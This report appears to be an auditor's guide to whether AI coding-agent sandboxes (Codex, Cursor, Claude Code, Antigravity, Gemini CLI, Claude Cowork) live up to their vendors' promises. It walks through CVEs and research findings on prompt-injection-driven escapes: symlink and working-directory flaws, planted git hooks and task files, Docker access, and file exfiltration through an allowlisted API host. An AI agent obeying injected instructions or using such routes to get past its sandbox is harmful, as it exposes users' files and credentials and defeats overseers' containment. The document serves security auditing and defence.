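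Cursor promised that its sandbox would limit an agent's writes to the workspace, but CVE-2026-50548 contradicts that promise. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), a copy of the public record, reports that the sandbox gave write access to a command's working directory, which the agent could influence. That directory is usually the workspace, which may be why nobody noticed the problem sooner.

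This flaw is nearly the same as the one in Codex. Cursor fixed it in version 3.0, released on 2 April 2026 according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws*. By then, OpenAI's Codex advisory had been public for more than six months. An auditor who reads an advisory for one agent should check rival agents for the same flaw. Searching the catalogue by type of flaw might not find the match, because GitHub classified the Codex flaw as improper input validation and Cursor's as path traversal.

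CVE-2026-50549 concerned files that the agent wrote itself. Before each write, Cursor checked that the path led inside the workspace. Such a check has to follow symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. According to Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), when Cursor could not work out where a path led, it used the path as given and wrote the file without asking for approval.

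Cursor's 2.0 promise covered only sandboxed commands, so a faulty check on the agent's own writes didn't by itself break the promise. But according to both records, a write outside the workspace could cause later commands to run without the sandbox, and then nothing in Cursor would limit where those commands could write.

To exploit either flaw, an attacker first needed the agent to read hostile instructions while doing a task for the user. SecurityWeek gives a reply from an MCP server as an example and calls the attacks "zero-click". The label is fair in that the user had no suspicious link to avoid and, as The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) points out, no approval prompt to refuse. It doesn't mean that an attacker could reach any Cursor user at will.

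Cato AI Labs found the two flaws and gave them a single name, DuneSlide, which makes them easy to mistake for one. SecurityWeek describes them as completely independent. Fixing only the working-directory flaw would have left the faulty path check in place, so an auditor should list them separately.

The records don't list any sandbox protection that survived. The writes happened with the user's privileges, so they shouldn't have been able to change files that only an administrator can change. An auditor can't apply OpenAI's assurance about the network to Cursor, because code that runs outside Cursor's sandbox is also outside its network limits. The entry for network protection should be "not stated".

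The records mark every version before 3.0 as affected, but Cursor's promise about the sandbox can only apply to versions that had one. The Hacker News dates the default sandbox to the 2.x line, which agrees with the changelog. Assuming that both flaws were present from the start, as the version range implies, the promise was false on Macs from 2.0 until 3.0. On Linux and Windows, the period begins when Cursor extended the sandbox to them.

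### Claude Code: writes from outside the sandbox

Anthropic wrote in the November 2025 copy of its sandboxing guide that a sandboxed command could not modify files outside the working directory "without explicit permission". One benefit it listed was "Cannot modify critical config files such as ~/.bashrc" (a file that a command shell runs when it starts). Anthropic's *How we approach security*, from October 2025, also said that Claude Code asks for explicit permission before it edits files.

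CVE-2026-39861 broke both promises in Claude Code versions before 2.1.64. A sandboxed command could create a link in the workspace that pointed outside it. If Claude Code's own process, which runs outside the sandbox, later wrote to a path through that link, it changed the file at the other end without asking the user. According to the advisory, as reproduced by NVD, neither the command nor Claude Code could on its own have written outside the workspace. An attacker first had to use prompt injection, through untrusted text in Claude's context, to make Claude run a command in the sandbox.

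Testing the sandbox alone would have missed this flaw. If a tester had asked Claude to create a file in the home folder, as Anthropic's guide now suggests, an affected version would have blocked it, because a sandboxed command could not write there directly. To find the flaw, a tester had to check what the unsandboxed part of Claude Code did with files that a sandboxed command had already changed.

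CVE-2026-55607 was a flaw in how Claude Code handled git's linked worktrees, which are additional working copies of a repository. The flaw could take Claude Code outside the sandbox, letting an attacker overwrite files in the user's home folder, including a shell start-up file, and so run code without Seatbelt's restrictions. NVD's *CVE-2026-55607 Detail* lists the affected versions as 2.1.38 up to, but not including, 2.1.163, which contains the fix. The promise about write access had changed little by the time of the advisory. In a copy of the guide from 26 May 2026, about a month earlier, Anthropic still described write access as covering the working directory and its subfolders.

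To exploit the worktree flaw reliably, an attacker needed the user to clone a malicious repository containing hidden instructions and run Claude Code in it. Developers often clone strangers' code, so this condition is easier to meet than it may sound. The advisory mentions only Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, so it is clear evidence of the flaw on Macs but leaves it uncertain whether Linux was affected.

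Anthropic doesn't say in either advisory which protections remained. In the link flaw, the sandboxed command itself stayed within its write limits. In the worktree flaw, code could run outside the sandbox, so the network limits probably didn't apply to it either.

### Was the operating system's mechanism sound?

In two of the five cases, the operating system's mechanism worked, but the vendor set the wrong boundary. In the other three, the harmful write came from a part of the product that the mechanism wasn't limiting.

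| Flaw | Where the mistake was | Did the operating system's sandbox limit the harmful write? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, CVE-2025-59532 | Code that set the writable folder | Yes, but with the wrong folder |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50548 | Code that set the writable folder | Yes, but with the wrong folder |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 | Cursor's own check of where a path led | Apparently not |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-39861 | Claude Code followed a link that a sandboxed command had made | No |
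| Claude Code, CVE-2026-55607 | Claude Code's handling of worktrees | No |

The Codex case gives the best evidence that the sandbox mechanism itself was sound. The network block kept working while the file limit was wrong, so the sandbox was clearly running and enforcing a policy. Codex used Seatbelt on Macs and Landlock on Linux, and the advisory doesn't limit the flaw to one operating system. A mistake in the code that configures both is a much simpler explanation than separate faults in two unrelated mechanisms.

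The description of Cursor's working-directory flaw suggests the same conclusion, but the record has no similar observation of a limit that held. Cursor's path-check flaw and both Claude Code flaws are not evidence that Seatbelt or bubblewrap is strong, because neither tool was in a position to block the harmful write.

The link flaw could also count as a fault in the sandbox. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "did not prevent" commands from creating the links. But Seatbelt and bubblewrap enforce the rules that Anthropic gives them, so Anthropic would have had to add a rule against such links. The other remedy is for the unsandboxed process to find out where a path leads before it writes. Anthropic gives this advice in a passage about Claude Cowork in its May 2026 overview, warning that a product has to resolve links before it checks a path. Cursor's path check followed this order but had an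 unsafe fallback for when it couldn't resolve a link.

A search through agent vendors' advisories will mostly turn up mistakes in the vendors' own code. Apple or the Linux kernel's developers would normally publish the advisory for a hole in Seatbelt or Landlock, and it might not mention coding agents. The five cases support Anthropic's remark that the weakest layer is the one a company builds itself, but they can't show how often the operating system's layer fails.

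The design may be partly to blame, as well as the individual bugs. When a product sandboxes each command separately, code outside the sandbox has to set the boundary repeatedly and then work with files that sandboxed commands have changed. Anthropic contrasts this with the first version of Claude Cowork, in which no process outside the virtual machine could grant the agent exceptions. If the user had put the whole agent in a container with only the project folder connected, these five mistakes would probably have done little damage outside that folder, because the model could not have connected another one. But the warning about links in Cowork shows that a product with a stronger boundary still needs correct code to decide what lies inside it.

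A sound mechanism can still enforce the wrong boundary, which matters when a vendor cites its mechanism as a reason for trust. Codex later moved from Landlock to bubblewrap on Linux, but that change alone wouldn't have fixed CVE-2025-59532, because Codex would have passed bubblewrap the same wrong folder. Likewise, Chrome's use of Seatbelt didn't protect Cursor's users from a policy that gave access to the wrong folder.

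### What the flaws did to the claims

For Codex, the narrow claim that commands can write only in the workspace was false from version 0.2.0 to version 0.38.0. The auditor should quote OpenAI's hedge that the sandbox was "designed to" restrict edits, but judge whether it enforced the limit an ordinary reader would take from the sentence. OpenAI could reply that a sandbox designed to restrict edits can still contain a bug, but if that reply were accepted, no flaw could ever count against a promise worded this way.

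In its announcement the same day, OpenAI went further and wrote that the sandbox "helps ensure Codex can't take harmful actions on your computer". This claim was too broad even without the flaw, because a sandbox that lets Codex edit a project also lets it delete the project's files. The words "helps ensure" make the claim almost impossible to refute, so CVE-2025-59532 is better evidence against the narrow promise in the system card.

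Cursor did not qualify its phrase "anywhere else", and the working-directory flaw disproved the claim for the 2.x line. The path-check flaw belongs in a separate entry on whether the agent's own writes stay in the workspace unless the user approves. If the auditor filed both flaws under "sandboxed commands", Cursor could fairly object that the path-check flaw did not belong there.

Anthropic said that a command could not modify files such as ~/.bashrc, which was specific enough to test. A command could not change these files directly, but in versions before 2.1.64 it could change them through Claude Code, so the protection that Anthropic described as a benefit did not hold. In the claude.com copy of its 2025 announcement, Anthropic also wrote that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". That was too broad even without a CVE, because the sandbox has only ever covered shell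 commands and a hijacked agent has other tools. A fix can make the claim about start-up files true again, but "fully isolated" will remain too broad unless the sandbox covers more than shell commands.

Even when a promise is precise, the version that one advisory lists as fixed may not be the first version in which the promise is true. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) lists 99 releases of Claude Code with the worktree flaw. Nineteen of them, from 2.1.38 to 2.1.63, also had the link flaw. Version 2.1.64 fixed the link flaw, but the worktree flaw remained until 2.1.163. Before 2.1.163, every version of the sandbox for Mac had at least one of the two flaws.

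In late April 2026, after the link advisory, an auditor could reasonably have written that the promise held again from version 2.1.64. By the end of June, the worktree advisory had shown that entry to be wrong for the whole period it covered. The entry should therefore name the flaw that the version fixed and give the date of the last search: "2.1.64 fixed CVE-2026-39861; no other exception known on 30 April 2026."

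The auditor should also rely on the stated range instead of the list of releases. The range includes 2.1.64, but OSV's list omits it, probably because OSV builds the list from version labels in the public repository and 2.1.64 has none. Someone who searched the list for 2.1.64 might conclude that the version was safe.

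## Checking what runs outside the sandbox

A sandboxed command can write only where it is allowed to and still harm the computer, because programs outside the sandbox may later act on what it wrote. In the invoice example, suppose the customer's bug report contains a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it by changing a settings file inside the project, which the sandbox allows. When the developer next opens the project in an editor, the editor reads the file and runs a command named in it with all the developer's permissions.

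Files like that are part of normal development. An editor looks in the project for the right copy of Python, and git runs small programs called hooks when the developer records a change. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) divides a sandbox's boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with the files it wrote. Vendors' documentation mostly covers the first two.

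Whether this counts as an exception depends on the wording of the promise, as in the Claude Cowork leak. The attack could break Anthropic's November 2025 promise that an attacker could not change the user's shell start-up file, even while it remains true that "a sandboxed command can write only in the workspace". An auditor who recorded only the promise about sandboxed commands would find nothing wrong.

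### Pillar's seven findings

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work for the security company Pillar, which published seven findings in July 2026 and sorted them into four patterns. One finding affected three products, so the table has nine rows. The outcomes come from Pillar's own posts, updated with CVE records published since then.

| Product and finding | Promise at issue | Pattern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
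| Antigravity, Mac sandbox policy | Terminal commands stay inside the sandbox | Incomplete denylist | Google called it valid but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity, task file | Secure Mode blocks writes to risky settings files | Project settings that act as code | Google called it valid but lowered its severity |
| Cursor, Python environment | Commands leave the sandbox only with approval | Project settings that act as code | Fixed in 3.1.2, CVE-2026-73217 |
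| Cursor, git data | Git's settings are protected | Project settings that act as code | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE pending in July |
| Cursor, hook settings | Commands leave the sandbox only with approval | Project settings that act as code | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE-2026-48124 |
| Codex, git command | Commands that skip approval only read | Command trusted by name | Fixed in 0.95.0, CVE pending in July |
| Cursor, Docker | Commands write only in the workspace and temporary folders | Powerful local service | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE-2026-73218 |
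| Codex, Docker | Commands write only in the workspace and temporary folders | Powerful local service | OpenAI paid for the report, marked it informational and declined a CVE |
| Gemini CLI, Docker | Commands write only in the project folder | Powerful local service | Google's team called the risk documented |

Vendors fixed five of the nine flaws. Cursor fixed all four that affected it, though users who stayed on version 3.0.0 still had the Python flaw. At the end of July, the CVE catalogue listed only one of Cursor's four, and two more entries appeared on 11 August.

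"Sandbox escape" describes some of these findings better than others. In the four about project settings, the product allowed the agent's write, and another program did the damage. In the Docker finding, the agent asked a program outside the sandbox to act for it. The Codex git command never ran inside the sandbox, and in the first Antigravity finding, the sandbox's own policy permitted the escape. An auditor should record each finding under the promise it concerns, because a vendor could fairly object to a verdict that "the sandbox" failed seven times.

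### Lists of what to block

Antigravity's Mac sandbox used Seatbelt with a policy that allowed everything it did not explicitly block. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, examined build 1.15.8 and found that the policy did not block an operating-system feature that let a command start a program outside the sandbox.

macOS has a second defence against this. It tags files that a sandboxed program creates and refuses to launch them as applications. In 2023 Apple fixed a way around the tag, but its fix relied on restrictions that Antigravity's permissive policy didn't impose. Seatbelt enforced the policy it received, so the fault lies with Google's policy, much as it lay with the vendors' own code when Codex and Cursor set the wrong writable folder.

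Antigravity's file-writing tools had a similar gap. According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* (Lisichkin, 2026), the tools blocked writes outside the project and, inside it, writes to git's folder and to several names in the editor's settings folder. They did not block the task file, which can make the editor run a command when a project opens. Antigravity inherits that feature from VS Code, the editor it is built on. The command ran only when the user reopened the project, and it ran outside Secure Mode.

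Lisichkin argues that adding the task file to Google's list of protected paths would not be enough, because the list already covered part of that file's folder and an attacker could use the next omission just as well. An auditor can therefore treat such a list as a claim about only the paths on it. If the vendor publishes the list, the auditor can at least compare it with the files that the editor and its common extensions run.

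### Project settings that act as code

Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code on Linux made its project settings file read-only inside the sandbox only if the file existed when the session started. In the most common case, the file did not exist, so the protection did not apply. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that a program in the sandbox could then create the file and add hooks to it. Claude Code would run those hooks with the user's permissions the next time it started.

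Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, who found the flaw, point out in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1* that most projects have no such file. A careful tester who first created one to see whether the sandbox protected it would have seen the protection work. Their report gives the severity as 7.7 on CVSS version 3.1, but OSV shows that the score belongs to version 4.0.

Codex and Cursor both failed to protect git's data. Aikido's *@openai/codex is vulnerable to Incorrect Permission Assignment for Critical Resource* (AIKIDO-2026-10070) covers Codex versions 0.1.0 to 0.80.0. The Landlock sandbox in these versions did not make git's folder read-only in time, so a sandboxed command could leave a hook there for git to run later. OpenAI fixed this in 0.81.0. In Cursor before version 2.5, a hijacked agent could change git's settings and hooks (CVE-2026-26268). Tenable notes that the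 user didn't have to do anything further, because git runs the commands in them automatically.

These two flaws had much the same effect but received very different ratings. Aikido calls the Codex flaw low risk, while Intruder and PT Security list the Cursor flaw as critical. Aikido marks its Codex entry as "Pre-CVE", so an auditor who searched only the CVE catalogue could easily have concluded that Cursor had this problem and Codex did not. The auditor also needs OpenAI's documentation from the time of version 0.80.0, because the promise of a read-only git folder in its June 2026 guide can't be used to judge a much older release.

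Cursor's fix in version 2.5 was incomplete. Its rules identified Git's data folder by path, but Git can keep its data in a folder with a different name. Pillar reported this gap as one of its seven findings, and Cursor closed it in 3.0.0. As with the two Claude Code flaws in the previous section, a record that said "true from 2.5" would have needed correcting.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), versions of Cursor before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from a project's Claude settings without asking the user specifically about them. The commands ran when the agent finished a turn, with no restart needed. A vendor that protects only its own settings files will miss cases like this if its product also reads another company's.

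NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) describes the Python flaw, in which an agent on a Mac replaced the copy of Python in a project's virtual environment, a folder that holds the project's own Python set-up. Microsoft's Python extension then ran the replacement outside the sandbox. Although the extension was Microsoft's, Cursor published an advisory and fixed the flaw in its own product, which is a useful precedent when another vendor says it isn't responsible for extensions.

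A container around the whole agent would probably have limited the damage from the misplaced writes in the previous section, but it helps much less if the host later runs something from a folder the container shares. Kalendarov and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's container on Linux and Windows had write access to the user's main Gemini settings folder. On Linux, they showed that a program in the container could change settings that Gemini CLI would load on the host at its next start, whichever project the user opened. The same folder held the user's Google login token.

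That finding conflicts with Google's August 2026 guide, which describes a container that can write to the project folder but can only read other connected folders unless the user changes this. When Kalendarov and colleagues published in April, Google had not fixed the problem or told them of a decision. Google may have changed the product by August, or the guide may not mention this folder because Gemini CLI connects it automatically. The auditor should mark Google's claim as disputed until someone tests a current version.

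Kalendarov and colleagues work for Cymulate, which sells attack simulations that include the flaws in their post. The company therefore has a commercial interest in their remark that sandboxes "may provide a false sense of security." But the Claude Code finding doesn't depend on their word, since Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid them a bounty.

### Commands and tools that skip the check

Codex kept a list of commands it considered safe to run without approval. Several git commands were on it because they normally only read. One of them can also write a file, depending on the options the model supplies, but Codex checked only the command's name. In a demonstration by Pillar Security, Codex asked the user before running a download program but ran the git command without asking. That command changed the project's git settings, and a later, routine use of git ran the attacker's program. OpenAI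 confirmed a severity score of 8.6 and fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0.

The report nearly failed at the first step because Bugcrowd, which received it for OpenAI, couldn't reproduce the attack. The model had refused the hidden instruction. Pillar replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that what matters is what happens when it complies. Pillar is right if the claim being checked is about a sandbox boundary, because a refusal leaves the boundary untested.

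OpenAI's tool for running a chosen program inside the Codex sandbox would have missed this flaw too, because Codex ran the git command outside the sandbox.

OpenAI later fixed another flaw in how Codex handles git. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) traces it to how Codex parsed the arguments to git commands. The notice doesn't mention the list of safe commands, so it isn't proof that the February fix failed, but it does suggest that git's many options are hard to control.

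CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reported in April 2026 on Lisichkin's earlier finding that one of Antigravity's built-in tools bypassed its Secure Mode. Secure Mode was supposed to run every command in a sandbox and stop the agent from writing outside the project. But Antigravity classed its file-search tool as part of the product, so the tool ran before Secure Mode could examine anything. SecurityWeek adds that Antigravity didn't properly check one of the tool's inputs, which let an attacker use a search to run other commands. Google had patched the flaw in late February and paid a bounty.

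Anthropic states in its guide that Claude Code's file tools run outside the sandbox. But a developer who chose Google's Secure Mode because it was the strictest setting had no way to know that a search tool was exempt from it.

### Who fixed the Docker finding

Docker Desktop lets developers run containers on a Mac. Its background service has access to many of the user's files, so an agent that can reach the service can use it to do what the sandbox stops the agent from doing directly. Lisichkin sent essentially the same report to Cursor, OpenAI and Google.

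Published summaries disagree about what was fixed. Cohen and colleagues list the finding in a single row for all three products and mark it as fixed. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* also reports it as resolved without separating the products. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors have patched while Google left its two Antigravity findings unpatched. That count can't be right, because only three vendors make the four products and Google is one of them.

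Lisichkin's (2026) detailed account, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, reports three different answers. The word "fixed" in the summary table is based only on Cursor's advisory.

Cursor agreed that there was a flaw and fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) gives 3.0.0 as the fixed version and limits the flaw to Macs with Docker Desktop and a related command-line tool installed. In affected versions, an agent could gain read and write access to the user's home directory and run commands on the host without a further approval prompt. According to Lisichkin, the user also had to have turned on network access for automatically run commands, a condition missing from the NVD record.

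OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but it marked the finding as informational and declined to issue a CVE. It reasoned that Codex blocks connections to such local services unless the user's active profile explicitly allows them, so a default session isn't exposed. Lisichkin's published set-up turns on network access and shows no separate permission for Docker. OpenAI was describing its "current permissions model", which may be newer than the version Lisichkin tested. If so, both accounts could be accurate, and the auditor should ask which version introduced the block.

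The Gemini CLI team replied that the finding was not a bug because its documentation already described the risks. Lisichkin doesn't quote the passage the team had in mind. The reply would be a good answer if the team meant a specific warning that sandboxed commands may control Docker, but not if it meant Google's general statement that sandboxing doesn't remove all risk.

The fair entry is therefore "fixed in Cursor 3.0.0; declined by OpenAI as dependent on settings; declined by Google as documented".

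### Has the user accepted the risk?

These different answers reflect a disagreement about what a user agrees to. Cohen and colleagues hold that an agent's reach includes everything it can write that the host later trusts. Some vendors reply that users who trust a project, or who open a local service to the agent, have accepted the consequences.

The vendors have a reasonable case. Opening a stranger's project was risky long before agents existed, because the project's settings could start programs. Editors based on VS Code have a feature called Workspace Trust, which asks users whether they trust a project before enabling such functions. A malicious project can already include a harmful task file, so an agent that writes a second one adds little risk. An agent's maker also cannot inspect every extension and background service on a customer's computer.

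But that argument applies only if the project itself is hostile. An agent also reads web pages, bug reports and library documentation, any of which can contain hidden instructions that lead it to change files in a legitimate project. The developer who clicked "trust" judged the files before the agent changed them. NVD's description of Cursor's hook flaw covers both cases with the phrase "a malicious workspace or agent-created file". Workspace Trust partly addresses malicious workspaces, but not agent-created files.

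Vendors have also partly conceded this point in their own designs. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all block certain paths inside the workspace because other programs may run what is there, and Antigravity blocked some settings files, apparently for the same reason. A vendor that does this can't easily argue that the user was responsible for a path or file it left out.

Mindgard reports that Antigravity requires users to work inside a trusted workspace. If users can't use the product without clicking "trust", the click is very little evidence of which risks they have weighed.

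Vendors sometimes change behaviour that they have said is not a security issue. Cursor first told Mindgard that running a program planted in a project was outside its definition of a security issue. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, now lists that behaviour in Cursor 3.2.16 for Windows as a high-severity flaw. In Cursor's forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, the company replied that Workspace Trust "remains the broader control" for untrusted repositories and confirmed that Cursor no longer looks for programs in the folder the user opens.

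OpenAI also fixed a flaw in how Codex handled configuration settings, even though exploiting it required the victim to open a malicious folder, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). So neither company consistently treats opening a folder as consent to whatever the folder contains.

Pillar's position also has a weakness. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent which can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". A coding agent's job is to write code that someone will run, so by that standard no useful coding agent has ever been sandboxed. It would be fairer to ask whether the developer chose to run the project. If the developer runs the agent's new tests in an ordinary terminal, the tests have the developer's full rights, as most developers would expect. But few would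 expect the editor to run a file just because they opened the folder or the agent finished its turn.

For local services, a similar question is whether the user knowingly gave the agent access. Someone who lists Docker as a permitted connection has done so, but someone who turns on network access to download a library has not knowingly given the agent control of Docker, even though a Mac treats both the download and the Docker connection as network use.

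#### Google's downgrade

Google classed both of Pillar's July findings in Antigravity as valid security vulnerabilities, then lowered their severity because they were "difficult to exploit". For the Seatbelt finding, it gave the reason as "social engineering or trusting a repository with indirect prompt injection". Techzine applies that reason to both findings, but it appears only with the Seatbelt finding in the answers that Cohen and colleagues reproduce. Google also said the reports were of exceptional quality. The Next Web, relying on another outlet, reported in July that Google had not patched either vulnerability.

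The downgrade is easier to defend for the Seatbelt finding. Lisichkin says the attack requires Secure Mode to be off, the terminal sandbox to be on, and commands to be set to run without approval. Secure Mode was on by default, so the user must have turned it off. Lisichkin replies that people choose automatic approval once they tire of clicking, and the evidence on approval fatigue supports this. Still, an attacker would need a victim with all three settings.

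The task-file attack worked with Secure Mode on. It required the agent to follow a hidden instruction and the user to reopen the project later, which developers do every day. Google's phrase "difficult to exploit" greatly understates that risk, unless the company meant that Antigravity's model usually refuses such instructions, in which case Google should have published the refusal rate.

Dependence on prompt injection can't fully explain why Google treated the task-file flaw differently from the file-search flaw, which it fixed in February. An attacker could also trigger the search flaw through hidden text in a file. Google may have had grounds for ranking the two differently, because the search flaw gave immediate results, whereas the task file had to wait for the project to be opened again.

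An audit should record a finding's severity separately from whether it disproves a vendor's promise, since even an unlikely attack can show that the promise was false. Google classified the findings as valid, which is enough to record them as exceptions. The audit should also include Google's reason for the downgrade.

### How vendors can close the gap

The simplest remedy is to make settings files read-only to the agent, even if they don't exist yet. For Claude Code, Kalendarov and colleagues recommend either this or making the whole settings folder read-only. They also recommend asking the user to confirm hooks from a newly found settings file before running them. This adds another prompt, but new hook files are rare enough that users might read it.

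The editor maker Zed goes further with git. Its agent can ask the user for other extra permissions, but not for permission to write to git's folder, because a hook planted there would run outside the sandbox. This restriction makes sense, because a request to write git data looks harmless, but a user who accepts it may be giving the agent access to their whole account. It is less convenient, since the developer in the invoice example would probably have to record the finished change themselves. Codex does let the user approve writes to git's folder.

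Zed is also unusually frank about what its sandbox doesn't cover: the agent's file-editing tool, MCP servers, outside agents connected to the editor and the ordinary terminal. It warns that an agent could add code that a language server (the program that checks code as the developer types) would build and run outside the sandbox. Zed calls the list of such routes "almost endless". An auditor has little reason to fault a vendor that discloses these gaps, and a developer who reads the warning knows to be careful about opening the agent's work.

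A vendor can check a command's full invocation, including its options, instead of just its name. Pillar Security suggests blocking the options that let a reading command write, but admits that someone would have to check every option git has. Removing git from the safe list would be more reliable but would produce more prompts. According to Docker, Cursor took a middle course after an earlier Pillar report and now requires approval for anything its parser can't classify. Docker, which sells a competing sandbox, argues that this closed the demonstrated attack routes but didn't solve the general problem. Zed similarly considers its own command rules useful guidance for a well-behaved agent but little obstacle to an attacker.

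Lisichkin recommends that sandbox policies begin by denying everything and then allow what the agent needs. That would have helped Antigravity on the Mac, but it would not have prevented the Docker problem, since the policies of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI already began that way, according to Lisichkin. Vendors have to restrict access to powerful local services separately.

Other remedies lie outside the sandbox. Lisichkin thinks the lasting fix is for editors to stop automatically running settings that an agent wrote. The editor would need to know who wrote each file, which macOS already tracks imperfectly by tagging files from sandboxed programs. Cohen and colleagues also recommend running helper programs under the same limits as the agent where possible. Pillar sells a product that tracks which files an agent wrote and what later ran them, so its support for tracking deserves some skepticism,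 although the idea follows naturally from the findings.

Cursor and Antigravity are editors as well as agents, so their makers can change what happens when a project opens. Anthropic and OpenAI have less control when a developer runs Claude Code or Codex in a terminal and opens the same folder in another company's editor. They can protect the files that common editors are known to run, but a promise that nothing the agent writes will run outside the sandbox would depend on software they don't make.

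## Checking promises about network access

In the invoice example, the project might contain real customer records, and the developer will want to know that the agent can't send them to a stranger. A vendor could promise that the agent's commands have no network access, that they can connect only to approved destinations, or that no data can leave. Each promise takes different evidence to refute, though readers often treat them as one. The second example in the table comes from Vercel, a hosting company whose Vercel Sandbox runs untrusted code for customers.

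| Promise | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Codex's default for commands | Any traffic that gets out, even a request to look up a site's address |
| Only approved destinations | Vercel's "Everything else is denied by default" | A connection from the sandbox to a host that nobody approved |
| No data can leave | "Cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers", in Anthropic's November 2025 guide | Data reaching an attacker by any route, approved or not |

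A command with no network access also satisfies the other two promises. A command that connects only to approved destinations may still get data to an attacker, and researchers have shown this in two products.

The third promise can't be literally true of an agent whose model runs on the vendor's servers, because the agent has to send the model pieces of the code. The auditor should restate it to say who must not receive the data, for example "a hijacked agent cannot get the user's files to anyone the user has not chosen". That wording also covers routes other than shell commands. In Claude Code, the page-fetching tool and local MCP servers don't go through the sandbox's network filter, so data could leave through them even if the filter were perfect.

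### How a filtering proxy decides

Anthropic's October 2026 guide describes how Claude Code would download a library from an approved registry for the invoice project's tests. On Linux, the download command runs in a private network with no outside connection. On a Mac, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. The command asks the proxy to connect to the registry by name, and the proxy checks the name against the allowed and denied domains. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its numeric address, refuses if the address is only a local one, and otherwise relays the traffic. A program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all, so this part of the design fails closed.

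Most of the relayed traffic is encrypted with TLS, the standard that protects web connections. The proxy doesn't decrypt it by default, so it can detect that the command is connecting to the registry, but not whether the command is downloading or uploading, or which account it is using.

Vercel's firewall intercepts connections without the program's cooperation, but it decides which ones to allow in much the same way. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the firewall reads the hostname from the unencrypted opening of a connection and checks both the hostname and the IP address. It ordinarily lets allowed traffic through without decrypting it, but customers can have it decrypt requests to particular sites and check details such as the path.

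If a filter checks only the destination, approving a site allows everything a visitor can do there. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 overview that it used to think of its allowlist as a destination filter, but now thinks an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant". Sites that host code libraries usually allow uploads as well as downloads. By this reasoning, Cursor's built-in list, which includes github.com and every address under googleapis.com, permits far more than installing packages. Tuttle recommends much narrower entries, such as a single storage area instead of a cloud provider's whole network.

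Users may also approve more than they realise. In Claude Code, a saved rule that lets the page-fetching tool open a site also lets sandboxed commands connect to it. Someone who only wanted Claude to read a library's documentation has then let every shell command connect to that server. Approvals in auto mode are narrower. In version 2.1.271 and later, Claude lists the extra hosts each command needs, a classifier reviews the list along with the command, and the approval expires when the command finishes.

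### Files that left through Anthropic's own address

Claude Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine and lets traffic out only to listed addresses. The list included Anthropic's API, because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic had designed the system so that a compromised Claude could reach only the folder the user had shared, unless the user connected other services.

An outside party reported to Anthropic that files could still leave the sandbox. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them by uploading other files from the folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. The proxy let the files through because the service was on its list of allowed destinations.

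In Anthropic's internal exercise, an emailed prompt caused credentials to be sent to an outside server. A strict allowlist would probably have blocked that transfer, but it did not help here because the attacker had an account at an address the product needed to reach.

Anthropic concluded that its "custom allowlist proxy was the piece that failed". That is a slightly odd lesson, because a proxy tested for twenty years would also have let the files out if it had enforced the same rule. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* instead treats the case as showing a limitation of domain allowlists. This reading is more useful for auditing other vendors, since any product that has to reach a service that accepts uploads could have the same problem.

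Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request made with someone else's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material on the sender's behalf. Anthropic put this check on the user's side because its servers can't tell a Cowork request apart from any other customer's request.

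The new check closes the reported route, but it applies only to Anthropic's API. An administrator who approves another service that accepts uploads must ask the same question about that service. An auditor should also ask Anthropic whether the check would still work if an agent gained full control of the machine it protects, because the new proxy runs inside that machine. Tuttle stresses that Vercel's firewall, by contrast, runs outside the microVM, where code inside can't disable it.

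Anthropic doesn't give the affected versions or the date of the fix in its account of the case. The claim record can include the flaw and the remedy, but a Cowork user can't use it to find out whether their own version had the problem.

### An approved server that passes data on

Vercel says its Sandbox has three network modes. The default allows unrestricted access to the public internet. The strictest mode denies all outgoing traffic, including name lookups, and the third permits only what the customer lists. In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported a flaw in the third mode.

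Two months earlier, Vercel had set an unusually high standard for this kind of filtering. Tuttle wrote on 11 August that the practical security boundary includes "every intentionally permitted destination" and that a sandbox has to account for every path untrusted code can use to communicate. A week later, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking the sandbox within two weeks. Under its rules, either reaching an unauthorised destination or getting data out counted as a breach of the network boundary.

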